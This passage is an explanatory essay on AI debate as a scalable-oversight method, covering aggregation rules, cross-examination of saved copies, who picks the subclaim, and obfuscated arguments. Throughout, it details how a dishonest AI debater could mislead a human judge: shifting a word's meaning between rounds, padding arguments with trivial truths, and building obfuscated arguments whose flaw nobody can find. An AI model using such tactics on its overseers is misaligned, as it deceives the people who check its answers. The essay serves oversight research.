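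In some cases, cumulative evidence makes a false claim easier to refute, because the proponent has to lie about more of it. Suppose the debaters use the majority rule for published papers, and the proponent says that 66 out of 99 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the proponent's labels are wrong, and the opponent has to find only one of them. If the proponent had said that 50 papers support the claim, a single wrong label could be enough to make it false, and Li and colleagues note that the opponent would have to check all 50.

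Some of what AI models know may be built up from many cases, which makes it much harder to debate. Barnes told Filan that debate works poorly, or at least very inefficiently, for knowledge of the form "this heuristic worked on all the training data". The judge could not check such a claim without going through the data, and could not do that every time a similar question came up. Repeated halving partly solves this, since the debaters could narrow a billion cases to a single disputed one in about 30 splits. But they would need to know how well the heuristic worked on each subset, and the judge would need to understand how they had defined the subsets. A model that learned the heuristic in training may have no list of cases to split.

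## What if every premise is true but the conclusion does not follow?

An argument can mislead without containing a false statement. In the physics puzzle about a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it, the water level stays the same when the cube melts. A dishonest debater could argue that the level falls, because the bubble makes the cube bigger than a solid cube of the same weight, and the air escapes. Both subclaims are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water whatever its size, and losing the air hardly changes the weight.

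An opponent who can challenge only subclaims has to dispute a true premise, and loses when the judge reaches a true leaf claim. Barnes and Christiano call this problem "misleading implications" and list it among those they encountered.

### Opening the inference step

Under the earlier rules of Barnes and colleagues, the honest debater can object to the structure of the argument, because neither subclaim covers how much water the cube pushes aside. The judge then has to understand what the subclaims were supposed to show and whether the objection undermines it. The honest debater has to explain this within the 250 characters available for all objections.

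The revised rules always include a separate branch for the inference step, which Barnes and Christiano call the "meta-debate" question: which main answer is better, given the questions and answers in that round? In the ice-cube debate, the honest debater would open this branch, then ask how much water a floating object pushes aside (its own weight) and whether losing the air changes that weight (barely). The judge can assume that the air escapes and only has to decide what follows.

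Treating the inference as its own branch narrows the judge's task but gives the opponent one more choice. A decomposition with ten subclaims now has eleven branches, and an opponent who disputes the wrong one can lose to a bad argument. If the flaw is a false subclaim, disputing the inference is a mistake, because the judge will assume the subclaim is true.

The formal protocols remove the choice by having everyone agree in advance on the rule for combining subclaims, called an aggregation rule. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, a proponent loses immediately if the rule rejects the decomposition or if their own answers to the subclaims lead to a different answer from the one they are defending.

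For counting primes, the rule could require that the parts of a split cover the whole range without overlapping, and that the total be the sum of their counts. A short program could apply this rule. A debater whose split left out 11 would lose before anyone checked any primes.

With such a rule, the judge never has to assess an inference during the debate, but people have to assess the rule beforehand. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify that correct answers to the subclaims always produce the correct answer to the claim. To keep verification easy, the rule may reject sound decompositions that are hard to verify, as long as it accepts most of the obviously valid ones. An honest debater whose only good argument is subtle may therefore be unable to make it.

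Rules for research are also harder to agree on than rules for counting. Someone might object to the majority rule for published papers by arguing that the papers all used the same unusual dataset, so their agreement means little. Once the debaters have accepted the rule, the opponent can dispute what each paper shows but not whether a majority of them is enough.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

Another way to deal with a bad inference is to turn it into a subclaim. The ice-cube argument would be valid if the dishonest debater added that a floating object pushes aside less water when it takes up less room. The honest debater could then dispute that subclaim, which is false.

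In 1895, Lewis Carroll showed why this cannot work for every inference. In his dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", Achilles argues that two sides of a triangle are equal to each other because things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and the two sides are equal to the same thing. The Tortoise accepts both premises but not the conclusion. Achilles asks him to accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees, has Achilles write this down as a third premise, and still does not accept the conclusion. Achilles now needs a fourth premise, saying that the conclusion follows from the other three, and so on without end.

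An opponent in a debate could behave like the Tortoise and dispute every inference. Each defence the proponent gives consists of more subclaims and another inference, which the opponent can also dispute. A dishonest proponent could exploit this too. Any defence of a bad inference must contain a flaw, but the flaw may again be in the inference, so every subclaim the judge reads may be true.

Nor does opening an inference always give the judge something simpler. Barnes and Christiano give an example from formal logic in which a debater defends a claim F by asserting A and "if A, then F". To defend the second of these, the debater picks another statement, C, and asserts two things:

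- C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

The arrow means "implies". Together, these two statements imply that A implies F, so the decomposition is valid. But each is longer than the statement it supports, and splitting them the same way would produce even longer ones.

A depth limit ends the regress without resolving it, because when the debate stops, the judge must still decide whether the subclaims support the answer. A judge who accepts the subclaims but cannot see what follows from them gets no further help from the debate. Irving and colleagues' free functor example depends on the judge being able to recognise a valid inference about objects they know nothing about. In the formal protocols, a program applies the aggregation rule, so a debater cannot accept all the answers and then refuse the result. But those protocols still depend on people having been right to accept the rule.

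### The iceberg's displacement

A debater can avoid refutation even when the opponent can dispute both the subclaims and the inference. The debater can use one meaning of a phrase to defend a subclaim and another to defend the inference, as with "between" in the debate about primes.

Barnes and colleagues saw this in a debate about an iceberg that contains an air bubble and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "Its displacement" could mean the volume of ice below the waterline, or the volume of ice and trapped air together.

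Suppose the iceberg consists of 900 kilograms of ice and a 200-litre air bubble that is entirely below the waterline. If we ignore the weight of the air, the iceberg has to push aside 900 litres of water to float. At first, 700 litres of ice and 200 litres of air do this. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until 900 litres of it are below the waterline.

| What "displacement" covers | Before | After | Does it increase? | Would an increase make a full tub spill over? |
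|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice only | 700 litres | 900 litres | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Ice and trapped air | 900 litres | 900 litres | No | Yes |

The argument as a whole does not hold under either meaning of "displacement." If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater can say that the word referred to the ice alone. If the honest debater denies that the water spills over, the dishonest debater can say that the word included the air.

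In this simple case, the honest debater could ask which meaning was intended. But Barnes and colleagues found several more possible meanings. "Displacement" could refer to the air the iceberg pushes aside as well as the water, and "weight" was ambiguous because the surrounding air slightly buoys the iceberg. Clearing up these ambiguities can take more text than the judge has time to read. The honest debater can try to explain that the other side has changed the meaning between rounds, but this didn't work reliably in practice. The judge can't simply penalise ambiguity either, since honest debaters also say ambiguous things.

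Narrowing makes the problem worse because it separates a small claim from the context that helped to explain it. Giving the debaters precise positions only partly solves this. The experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) required each debater to defend a specific statement, one true and one false, partly to stop them drifting towards the same position in different words. That fixes the claims under debate, but not the meaning of every term the debaters use to support them.

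### Questioning a copy that doesn't know what comes next

Barnes and colleagues adopted cross-examination as the remedy, which also settled what "between" meant. It works because the copy being questioned was saved when the proponent made the statement. That copy has no information about which branch the debate followed later, so it cannot choose the meaning that suits that branch.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice. If the copy says only ice, the honest debater attacks the inference, because more ice below the waterline does not mean more water is pushed aside. If it says ice and air, the honest debater attacks the subclaim, because the combined volume has not increased. If the copy avoids the question, the honest debater can show the judge that it refused to answer.

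Questions and answers can each be up to 200 characters long. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge sees only the exchanges a debater chooses to quote. A debater can ask the same question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to quote. If the copy says "only ice" 70% of the time and "ice and air" the rest of the time, ten independent attempts have about a 97% chance of producing both answers, which the honest debater can quote to show that the other side is inconsistent. But a dishonest debater can also repeat a question in search of one careless answer from an honest opponent.

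This is easy with language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that developers can run several copies of a model or remove the earlier messages from its context. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the procedure as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate, asking it whether a statement is true, and bringing the answer back into the debate. In the prover-estimator protocol, the proponent is also questioned in the last round without the rest of the debate in its context.

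Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use separate copies to stop a debater from inventing convenient random outcomes, such as 20 heads in a row. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result is random as long as one of the numbers is random and independent of the other.

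With human debaters, Barnes and colleagues needed substitutes for copying. In one version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can restart the debate from the round the question was about. This relies on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back forever. In another version, each debater has a teammate who waits outside. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's teammate reads the debate only up to the original statement and answers the same question. Alice's teammate then sees both answers and tries to identify which came from Bob's teammate. A correct guess wins the debate for Alice's team. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version when they described it, and a reader objected that a team with less than a 50% chance of winning should always call for the test, since a blind guess is right half the time.

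### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also lets debate solve more problems in theory. Suppose the debaters use repeated halving on a computation that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps and has a memory too large for the judge to read. At each midpoint, the proponent can give only a short description of the memory, and an enormous number of states could match that description.

After a few rounds, the descriptions of the start, midpoint and end of the disputed stretch are all ambiguous. Many possible midpoints may fit the start, and many others may fit the end, even though none fits both. In this large-scale version of the iceberg problem, the opponent cannot find out which half to dispute by asking a manageable number of questions.

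With cross-examination, the opponent can ask a copy of the proponent, saved at the start of the debate, for the value of any bit of memory at any step. If, for each such question, the copy gives one answer more than half the time, those answers together describe the entire computation, even though nobody has written it down.

If the final result is wrong, this description must contain a wrong step. The proof assumes that the debaters are copies of each other and each knows everything the other knows, so the opponent can predict the answers and tell which half contains the wrong step. After *n* halvings, the debaters disagree about one step, which involves only a few bits. If the proponent states those bits as its earlier copy would have, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If the proponent changes a bit, the opponent asks the earlier copy for that bit several times and shows the judge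 the contradiction.

In the same way, a debater can commit to an exponentially long proof without writing it out. This extends debate from PSPACE to **NEXP**, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in exponential time. NEXP contains PSPACE and is widely believed to be larger. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) uses "cross-examination" for a different method, in which the opponent points to one error in a written-out computation. That method does not extend debate to NEXP.

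The NEXP result is weak evidence of what real models could do, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* ranks debate with cross-examination above ordinary debate, but notes that even ordinary debate covers a smaller class of problems when the debaters don't play optimally. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can compute only for polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP except that the judge checking the written proof can use randomness and has a small chance of error.

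A reader of the 2020 write-up also questioned the assumption that each copy knows everything the other knows. Two copies of a model racing to solve different puzzles would each focus on their own puzzle, and two debaters might each focus on their own side of the argument. One person replied by suggesting that both debaters share the model's internal computation as well as its weights, but called such details uncertain.

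### Why training might never settle

Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but they worried about its effects in training. A dishonest debater would want its copies to agree with each other while remaining unpredictable to its opponent. Because the opponent is also a copy, anything that helps the dishonest debater's copies coordinate may also help the opponent predict them.

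Barnes and colleagues compare debate with cross-examination to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other, and teammates lose if they make different moves, but they cannot coordinate in secret. If a team always plays rock, the other team can always play paper. If a team chooses at random, its two players will often make different moves and lose. Whatever one team does, the other has a reply that wins more often than it loses, so there is no equilibrium when a team can change both players' strategies together. Barnes and colleagues think debate with cross-examination may have no equilibrium for the same reason. Training could then keep moving from one strategy to another without settling on honesty.

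## Who should choose the subclaim to open?

Cross-examination can settle what every subclaim means, but that doesn't help if the debate then opens a true subclaim instead of the false one. Whoever chooses the subclaim therefore has a lot of influence over who wins.

### The opponent

The opponent usually chooses, as when Bob picks the half in which Alice's count of primes is wrong. An opponent who always knows which subclaim is false reaches a false leaf every time, so no other selector can do better.

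The 2018 proof assumes the debaters can tell which subclaim is false, because it gives them unlimited computing power. Li and colleagues point out that finding the false subclaim may take far more computation than writing the decomposition did. A real model might therefore be unable to find it.

An opponent can also find questions that a person would never think to ask. Irving and colleagues compare debate with amplification, a related training method where a person breaks a question into subquestions, a model answers them, and the person combines the answers. Amplification works only if the person's subquestions can expose a wrong answer, which is difficult when there are very many to choose from. Suppose Alice recommends one vacation destination out of a million. An opponent who knows a better one can name it, and the judge only has to compare the two. Without the opponent, finding the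 best destination takes a tree of pairwise comparisons about 20 levels deep.

When the argument is sound, though, choosing the branch lets a dishonest opponent seek out a true leaf that the judge will get wrong.

### The dishonest debater

In their physics debates, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose the subclaim "in order to be conservative". This was possible only because they had assigned one person to defend the wrong answer. In real training nobody knows which debater is dishonest, so this method is useful only for testing a protocol.

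The choice was limited to challenged objections. In the debate about primes up to 20, the honest debater objected only to the count up to 10, so the dishonest debater had no safe branch to open.

Suppose the honest debater had not known which half was wrong and had objected to both. The dishonest debater could have challenged both objections, opened the one about the primes from 11 to 20, and won, because that count was correct. If the honest debater had been allowed to choose, a guess would have been right half the time. Letting the dishonest debater choose therefore does little harm to an honest debater who knows where the flaw is and objects only there, but it removes any benefit from guessing.

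If honest debaters win reliably under this rule, they should also win when someone friendlier chooses, since the dishonest debater could already open any branch that a friendlier selector could. This inference depends on how well the dishonest debater plays, because one who overlooks the safest branch for their side makes the honest side look stronger than it is. To address this problem, Barnes and colleagues planned to try to break any protocol that seemed to work, using more debates, harder questions, outside attackers and perhaps a bounty.

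A loss for the honest debater is harder to interpret. Barnes and colleagues were willing to count a single question as a negative result if some dishonest strategy reliably won on it. But when the dishonest debater also chooses the branch, the strategy may depend on that choice. Rerunning the debate with the honest debater choosing would help to show whether it does. If the honest debater then won, the dishonest debater's choice of branch caused the first loss. Another loss would point to a different problem, such as a flaw that the honest debater could not find or that the judge could not recognise.

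### A coin toss between two proposals

Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano suggested letting both debaters propose a branch and choosing between the proposals at random. That way, nobody needs to know which debater is honest, and neither debater fully controls the choice.

How well a coin toss works depends mostly on depth. Suppose a false claim has one false subclaim at each level, the honest debater always proposes it, and the dishonest debater always proposes a true one. The debate reaches the false leaf only if the honest debater wins every toss, which has a probability of 2<sup>−*d*</sup> at depth *d*. At a depth of six, that is one in 64, whether each decomposition has ten subclaims or a hundred. It would take about 190 debates to have a 95% chance of reaching the false leaf at least once. With repeated halving, the coin toss is no better than picking a half at random, which is also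 right half the time.

The dishonest debater can also waste its turns. Barnes and Christiano found that it could ask the same question again and reopen it whenever it won the toss, so that the debate never reached anything the judge could understand. They responded by deducting a little from a debater's score for choosing a branch.

An early experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests that shared control can still work much better than choosing at random. The judge was an image classifier that identified a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing three pixels each, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time. This rose to 88.9% when the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. These conditions were much more favorable to debate than a real argument would be. Neither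 debater could lie about a pixel, there were no subclaims to decompose, and the debaters could test thousands of continuations on the judge before each move.

### The judge

A judge can influence the choice by asking questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, with people in every role. The debaters argued over questions about science fiction stories that they had read and the judge had not. In each round, the judge could question the debaters, ask for evidence on a particular point, or tell a debater what they still had to show. The judge also showed the debaters a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue, with a small penalty for each extra round. The debaters replied in up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations from the story.

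The judge in these debates could decide which points to pursue, as the selector does in a recursive debate. But the debates were not recursive, since nobody had to break a claim into subclaims and the judge weighed the whole exchange at the end.

If the judge chooses the subclaim, the debate can address whatever is confusing the judge. Debaters may spend a round on something the judge already accepts, or skip a step that seems obvious only to the debaters. A judge who can interrupt can ask about the missing step.

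A judge's confusion is a poor guide to where the flaw is, because the judge won't think to question a lie that matches their expectations. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time, and no opponent points out what the expert is hiding. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. They could ask questions in both formats, so the difference is a rough measure of what an opponent adds when the judge can already steer the discussion.

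Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies with a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning sometimes revealed it, but Michael and colleagues expect this to become harder as experts get better at hiding evidence or have more of it to hide.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy also resembles the ordinary situation of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. It cites two later sets of experiments that also found judges less accurate in consultancies than in debates. Debate showed no advantage when Michael and colleagues replaced the human experts with GPT-4. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued alone for the wrong answer.

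Judges also made mistakes when they had an opposing debater to help them. In 38% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater played to a false intuition. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. These percentages describe only about two dozen wrong verdicts, and some debates had more than one of these problems. Requiring a second round would easily prevent judges from stopping that early. The other two problems are more worrying if the judge chooses the subclaim, because a judge who has missed an argument or trusts a false intuition is unlikely to ask about it.

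The study can't show how much the judges' questions helped, because it had no debates with silent judges. Earlier debates on similar questions, without judge interaction, had not significantly improved accuracy. But those debates lasted only one or two turns, and the judges could skim the story.

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the same line of research, Bowman (2023) proposed training AI debaters in this format. A human judge would hold an open conversation with two models, and training would reward each model according to the judge's final confidence in its side. The judge could stay at 50–50 even if one debater had argued much better but had not fully justified its answer. Many debates might end without a verdict, but the verdicts judges did give should be reliable.

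An audience member asked what would happen if both models were confidently wrong about the same thing. Bowman replied that the human would have to check everything, and that a successful case would often be close to a proof and might be very long. Bowman's judge has to be convinced directly, and cannot accept a subclaim just because the opponent did not dispute it. Checking everything gives some protection against an opponent who misses a flaw, but it loses much of the time that narrowing is meant to save. Bowman acknowledged that the method fails if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge, or if people have blind spots that training cannot remove.

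### A uniform random draw

Finally, the debate could open a subclaim at random, with each equally likely. If every level has one false subclaim among *q*, the debate reaches the false leaf with probability *q*<sup>−*d*</sup>. For a width of 10 and a depth of 6, this is the one in a million mentioned earlier.

Repeating the debate does not fix this method. It would take about three million debates to have a 95% chance of reaching the false leaf at least once, but only a million rulings to judge every leaf. Barnes and Christiano note that anyone who could check that many steps would not need a complicated debate. That person could have both debaters write out their whole arguments and run a model trained to imitate a human judge on every step.

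A random draw is attractive because it requires no expertise and nobody can steer it. The proponent has to commit to the subclaims before the draw, so it cannot move the flaw to a different one afterwards. The draw also helps honest proponents. If a judge would wrongly reject 1% of the leaves in a sound argument, the proponent loses about 1% of the debates, whereas a dishonest opponent who chose the leaf could pick one of those.

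A dishonest proponent can still make a false subclaim harder to find by padding the argument. Surrounding it with 99 trivial truths instead of nine cuts the chance of drawing it from 10% to 1% at each level. A protocol that uses random draws therefore has to limit the number of subclaims at each level or weight the draw toward those that matter most.

Random draws work much better when a conclusion can be false only if many of its leaves are false. In a full tree where every decomposition has the same width, each leaf is equally likely to be drawn, so the chance of reaching a false one equals the share of leaves that are false. If 10,000 of the million leaves are false, each debate has a 1% chance of reaching one, and about 300 debates have a 95% chance of reaching at least one.

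The errors have to be numerous compared with the size of the tree. Barnes and colleagues point out that each random halving rules out about half of the remaining errors. If an argument contains 1,000 scattered errors, about one will be left after ten halvings. After 20, the chance that any are left is about one in 1,000.

With some ways of combining evidence, a liar has to make many false subclaims. In the example of the 99 papers, a proponent who falsely claims that 66 of them support a conclusion must have mislabelled at least 17. Li and colleagues observe that an opponent can therefore pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one-in-four chance of finding a lie, without knowing which papers are good. If the odds were the same at each of three levels, the debate would reach a false leaf about once in 60 attempts. If each claim instead depended on all 99 of its subclaims being true,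 the lie would need only one false subclaim at each level, and random picks would reach the false leaf about once in a million attempts.

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use random checks instead of an opponent. As in cross-examination, they question a saved copy of an AI system. They save the copy after the system has worked out its account of a computation, and they return to it before each question. The method fails if the system has stored notes somewhere that rewinding does not reset.

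They tested the method on computations that relied on up to 2<sup>26</sup> (about 67 million) judgements by an image classifier. The checker typically examined only about 76 of them and had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. Checking 76 judgements gives that much assurance only if roughly 30% of all the judgements would have to be wrong to produce a false result. Most long arguments can reach a false conclusion with far fewer errors.

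Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing each question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would reduce honest mistakes, but it would not make a lie easier to find by random checking. Suppose a conclusion fails if any one of a million judgements is false. If 100 people answer each question, the conclusion can fail because of 51 false answers out of 100 million, an even smaller share. Asking more people helps a random check only when the conclusion rests on a few judgements.

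### The selectors compared

The table below assumes that the proponent is defending a false claim in a tree of width 10 and depth 6, with one false subclaim at each level. It leaves out the proponent as a selector because a dishonest proponent would normally avoid the flaw. However, the prover-estimator protocol, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, reverses the usual rule and lets the proponent choose. The opponent assigns a probability to each subclaim, and the proponent must find a probability that is wrong.

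| Selector | What it must know | How a debater could abuse it | Chance of reaching the false leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Which subclaim is false at every level | Steer a sound argument to a leaf the judge will get wrong | Certain if the opponent always knows |
| Dishonest debater (tests only) | Which branches are safe to open | Steer away from the flaw | None, unless the honest debater leaves no other branch to open |
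| Coin toss between proposals | The honest debater must know which subclaim is false | Reopen the same question repeatedly | 1 in 64 |
| Judge | Which points need checking | Play to the judge's false intuitions | Depends on the judge |
| Uniform random draw | Nothing | Pad the argument with true subclaims | 1 in 1,000,000 |

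## What if neither debater can find the false subclaim?

A dishonest proponent can split a false claim into subclaims that neither debater can settle. The opponent then loses the advantage of choosing a branch, because, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes, no way of picking the false subclaim beats guessing at random. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in December 2020. An **obfuscated argument** has a few wrong steps among too many to search, and neither debater can locate the flaw, although both may know that one exists.

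Researchers had known for years that perfect play in a debate could take more computation than any real debater has. Barnes and Christiano found that people debating in ordinary language could often create this situation on purpose. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown this by experiment. They had instead written a number of such arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a debater could become good at producing them with practice.

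### A factor that nobody can find

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two secret primes. If a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, the honest debater can show that this is false without knowing either factor. One simple test is to divide 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> by *n*, which leaves a remainder of 1 if *n* is an odd prime. Dividing 2<sup>14</sup> (16,384) by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime, and the calculation doesn't use its factors, 3 and 5. A computer can run tests like this on a 617-digit number in well under a second.

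Checking a proposed factor of a large number takes a single division, but finding the factors is much harder. According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, the largest RSA number factored by September 2026 had 260 digits. The previous record, a 250-digit number, reportedly took tens of thousands of computers several months.

The dishonest debater exploits this gap. Any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the debater only has to deny that such a factor exists. The debater picks a number *X* and makes two subclaims: there is no factor up to *X*, and there is none between *X* and the square root. Exactly one of these is false. If the debater chooses *X* so that the factor is equally likely to be on either side, the opponent cannot tell which. An opponent who could always tell could factor RSA-2048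 by repeating the split until the factor was found.

After 20 splits, there are about a million intervals, and only one contains the factor. An opponent who guesses at every split reaches it in about one debate in a million. Even then, the debate would need roughly 1,000 more splits to reach a single number that the judge could test by division. Listing all the intervals at once doesn't help. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up to the work on doubly-efficient debate, points out that the opponent would then have to check every one.

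The same trick works whenever the question is whether something exists. The proponent divides up the possibilities and denies that any part contains an example, and the opponent can win only by producing one.

The honest debater can offer a proof that the primality test is reliable and say that one of the two subclaims must be false. But the dishonest debater can reply that there must be a mistake somewhere in the proof. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this reply would work in a real debate about RSA-2048, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. Failing to find a mistake would then be evidence that the proof is correct. They use the example because it is simple, and think more realistic arguments are harder to tell apart.

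### One false leaf among four

The second example uses formal logic, where "if A, then F", written A ⇒ F, is false only when A is true and F is false. The dishonest debater wants to defend a claim F that both debaters know is false. This debater picks a statement A that neither can settle, such as "the coin in this sealed box shows heads", and makes two subclaims, A and A ⇒ F. The second subclaim is false if the coin shows heads, and the first is false if it shows tails.

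The debater then picks two more statements of the same kind, B and C, and uses them to split each subclaim again:

- B ⇒ A, and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A, which together support A
- C ⇒ (A ⇒ F), and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F), which together support A ⇒ F

Both decompositions are valid, so the opponent gains nothing by disputing an inference step. Exactly one of the four leaves is false, and the three coins determine which one.

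| A | B | C | The false leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| True | Either | False | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| False | True | Either | B ⇒ A |
| False | False | Either | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

If each coin is fair, each leaf has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. The debater can split any statement S in the same way, using a new coin D, into D ⇒ S and (D ⇒ S) ⇒ S. Both parts are true if S is true, but if S is false, exactly one is false, and D determines which. Each further level doubles the number of leaves without adding another false one. The chance that a given leaf is false falls to one in eight after three levels, one in 1,024 after ten and about one in a million after 20.

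An argument about coins in boxes wouldn't impress a judge, so Barnes and Christiano also describe how to make a similar argument in ordinary language. The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each claim in the same way. After many repetitions, either the debater is defending something true, or the judge has been asked to assume so many false things that the wrong answer follows easily.

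Researchers studying debates about physics puzzles found that, as far as they could tell, every one of their puzzles allowed an argument whose false subclaim neither debater could find. They drew argument trees for three of the puzzles and saw no easy way to find the flaw except by looking at every claim.

### Dividing 64 errors

The dishonest argument can also contain many errors, as long as the tree is deep enough to dilute them. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the debaters count the numbers in a large range that have some property. They can count exactly in small ranges but must use a slightly inaccurate rule of thumb in larger ones. They do, however, know the exact total for the whole range.

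Suppose the true total is 1,000,000 and the dishonest debater claims 1,000,064. The rule of thumb gives 520,010 for the first half and 479,980 for the second, which add up to 999,990. This is 74 short of the claimed total, so the debater adds 37 to each half and claims 520,047 and 480,017. On average, each count is 32 too high, half of the original lie of 64. The opponent has only the same rule of thumb, which gives no reason to suspect one half more than the other.

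The debater repeats this at every level. If the rule of thumb is fairly accurate, the excess falls from 64 to 32, then 16, and reaches about one after six halvings, since log<sub>2</sub> 64 = 6. Until then, it hardly matters which half the opponent opens, because both are wrong. After that, about one error is left, and the opponent has to guess which half contains it at each level. If the ranges become small enough to count only after 16 halvings, the opponent has to guess correctly about ten times in a row, which happens in roughly one debate in 1,000.

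The number of halvings the opponent can tolerate grows only with log<sub>2</sub> of the number of errors, so telling a bigger lie hurts the dishonest debater very little. With 64,000 errors instead of 64, the opponent could tolerate only about ten more halvings.

### Honest arguments can look the same

If the judge responds by distrusting any long argument that depends on every step being right, they could end up distrusting honest arguments too. When Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for two of their puzzles, each had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in, and an error in any one of many claims could have undermined the whole argument.

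If neither debater can find the false subclaim in a flawed argument, the honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, so the judge hears almost the same debate in both cases. One debater says that every step is very likely to be right, and the other says that with so many steps, at least one is probably wrong. A judge who believes arguments unless someone locates a flaw will believe obfuscated ones, while a judge who rejects arguments whenever someone alleges a flaw will reject sound ones too.

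Checking one leaf at random gives the judge little evidence about whether the whole argument is sound. Suppose the judge thinks an argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false leaf among 1,024. If a randomly chosen leaf is true, the probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to about 50.02%. The judge would have to check 973 leaves to have a 95% chance of finding the false one, if there is one.

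Another possible warning sign is that the argument is not the debater's real reason for believing the answer, though this may be true of honest debaters as well. An expert often reaches an answer using concepts and instincts that a layperson does not share, and has to replace them with many small steps to explain it. The expert may be right about the answer but poor at spotting errors in the explanation, because it is organised so differently from their own thinking.

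### What debate can still verify

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real models would learn compact representations of arguments far too large to write out, and could unpack any disputed part. They concluded that this was too optimistic. If the debaters don't know where to look for a flaw, the judge can trust only arguments in which a random search would find one. These arguments are either small enough to search or robust enough that only many errors could make them fail.

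This is why debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only conclusions in MA, a class close to NP, instead of everything in PSPACE or NEXP. A proof in MA must be short enough to write down, so a long tree that exists only implicitly no longer counts as a proof.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows how recursion loses its advantage. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps that people can't judge, and each of those steps expands into 1,000 smaller steps that people can judge. Writing out the whole argument would take a million steps. With recursion, the proponent writes the 1,000 original steps and then expands only the one that the opponent disputes, for a total of 2,000. But if the opponent doesn't know which step is wrong, finding it means expanding all 1,000, which again takes a million steps.

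Debate can still help people check arguments that are too long for them to read, but only if the arguments are small compared with the computation available for training. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by such arguments. An expert can have good reason to be 90% sure of something without being able to write an argument that a layperson could follow at every step. Barnes and Christiano expect the same problem to affect amplification, where someone can break a question into subquestions that the model does not know how to answer.

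*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how developers might argue that a system trained through debate is safe. It treats obfuscated arguments as the main way the training could fail to reward the answers a full examination would support.

### Possible answers

One reader of the 2020 post suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge can understand. Either debater could then quote a passage from the other's argument and ask which sentences support it. This would stop the factoring trick, because the dishonest debater would have to rule out more candidates than any computer could list. Someone replied that this would work and was close to how people would probably run debates in practice, but that it would also exclude any honest argument too long to write down. The suggestion therefore brings debate back to MA. In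 the pull-request example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

Another reader suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the other side's argument is obfuscated. But the reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, she might find an argument fishy because arguments about energy are usually simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. A judge who has never studied the subject is in the same position. An expert's sense that an approach is needlessly messy may come from having solved hundreds of problems rather than from an argument the judge could follow.

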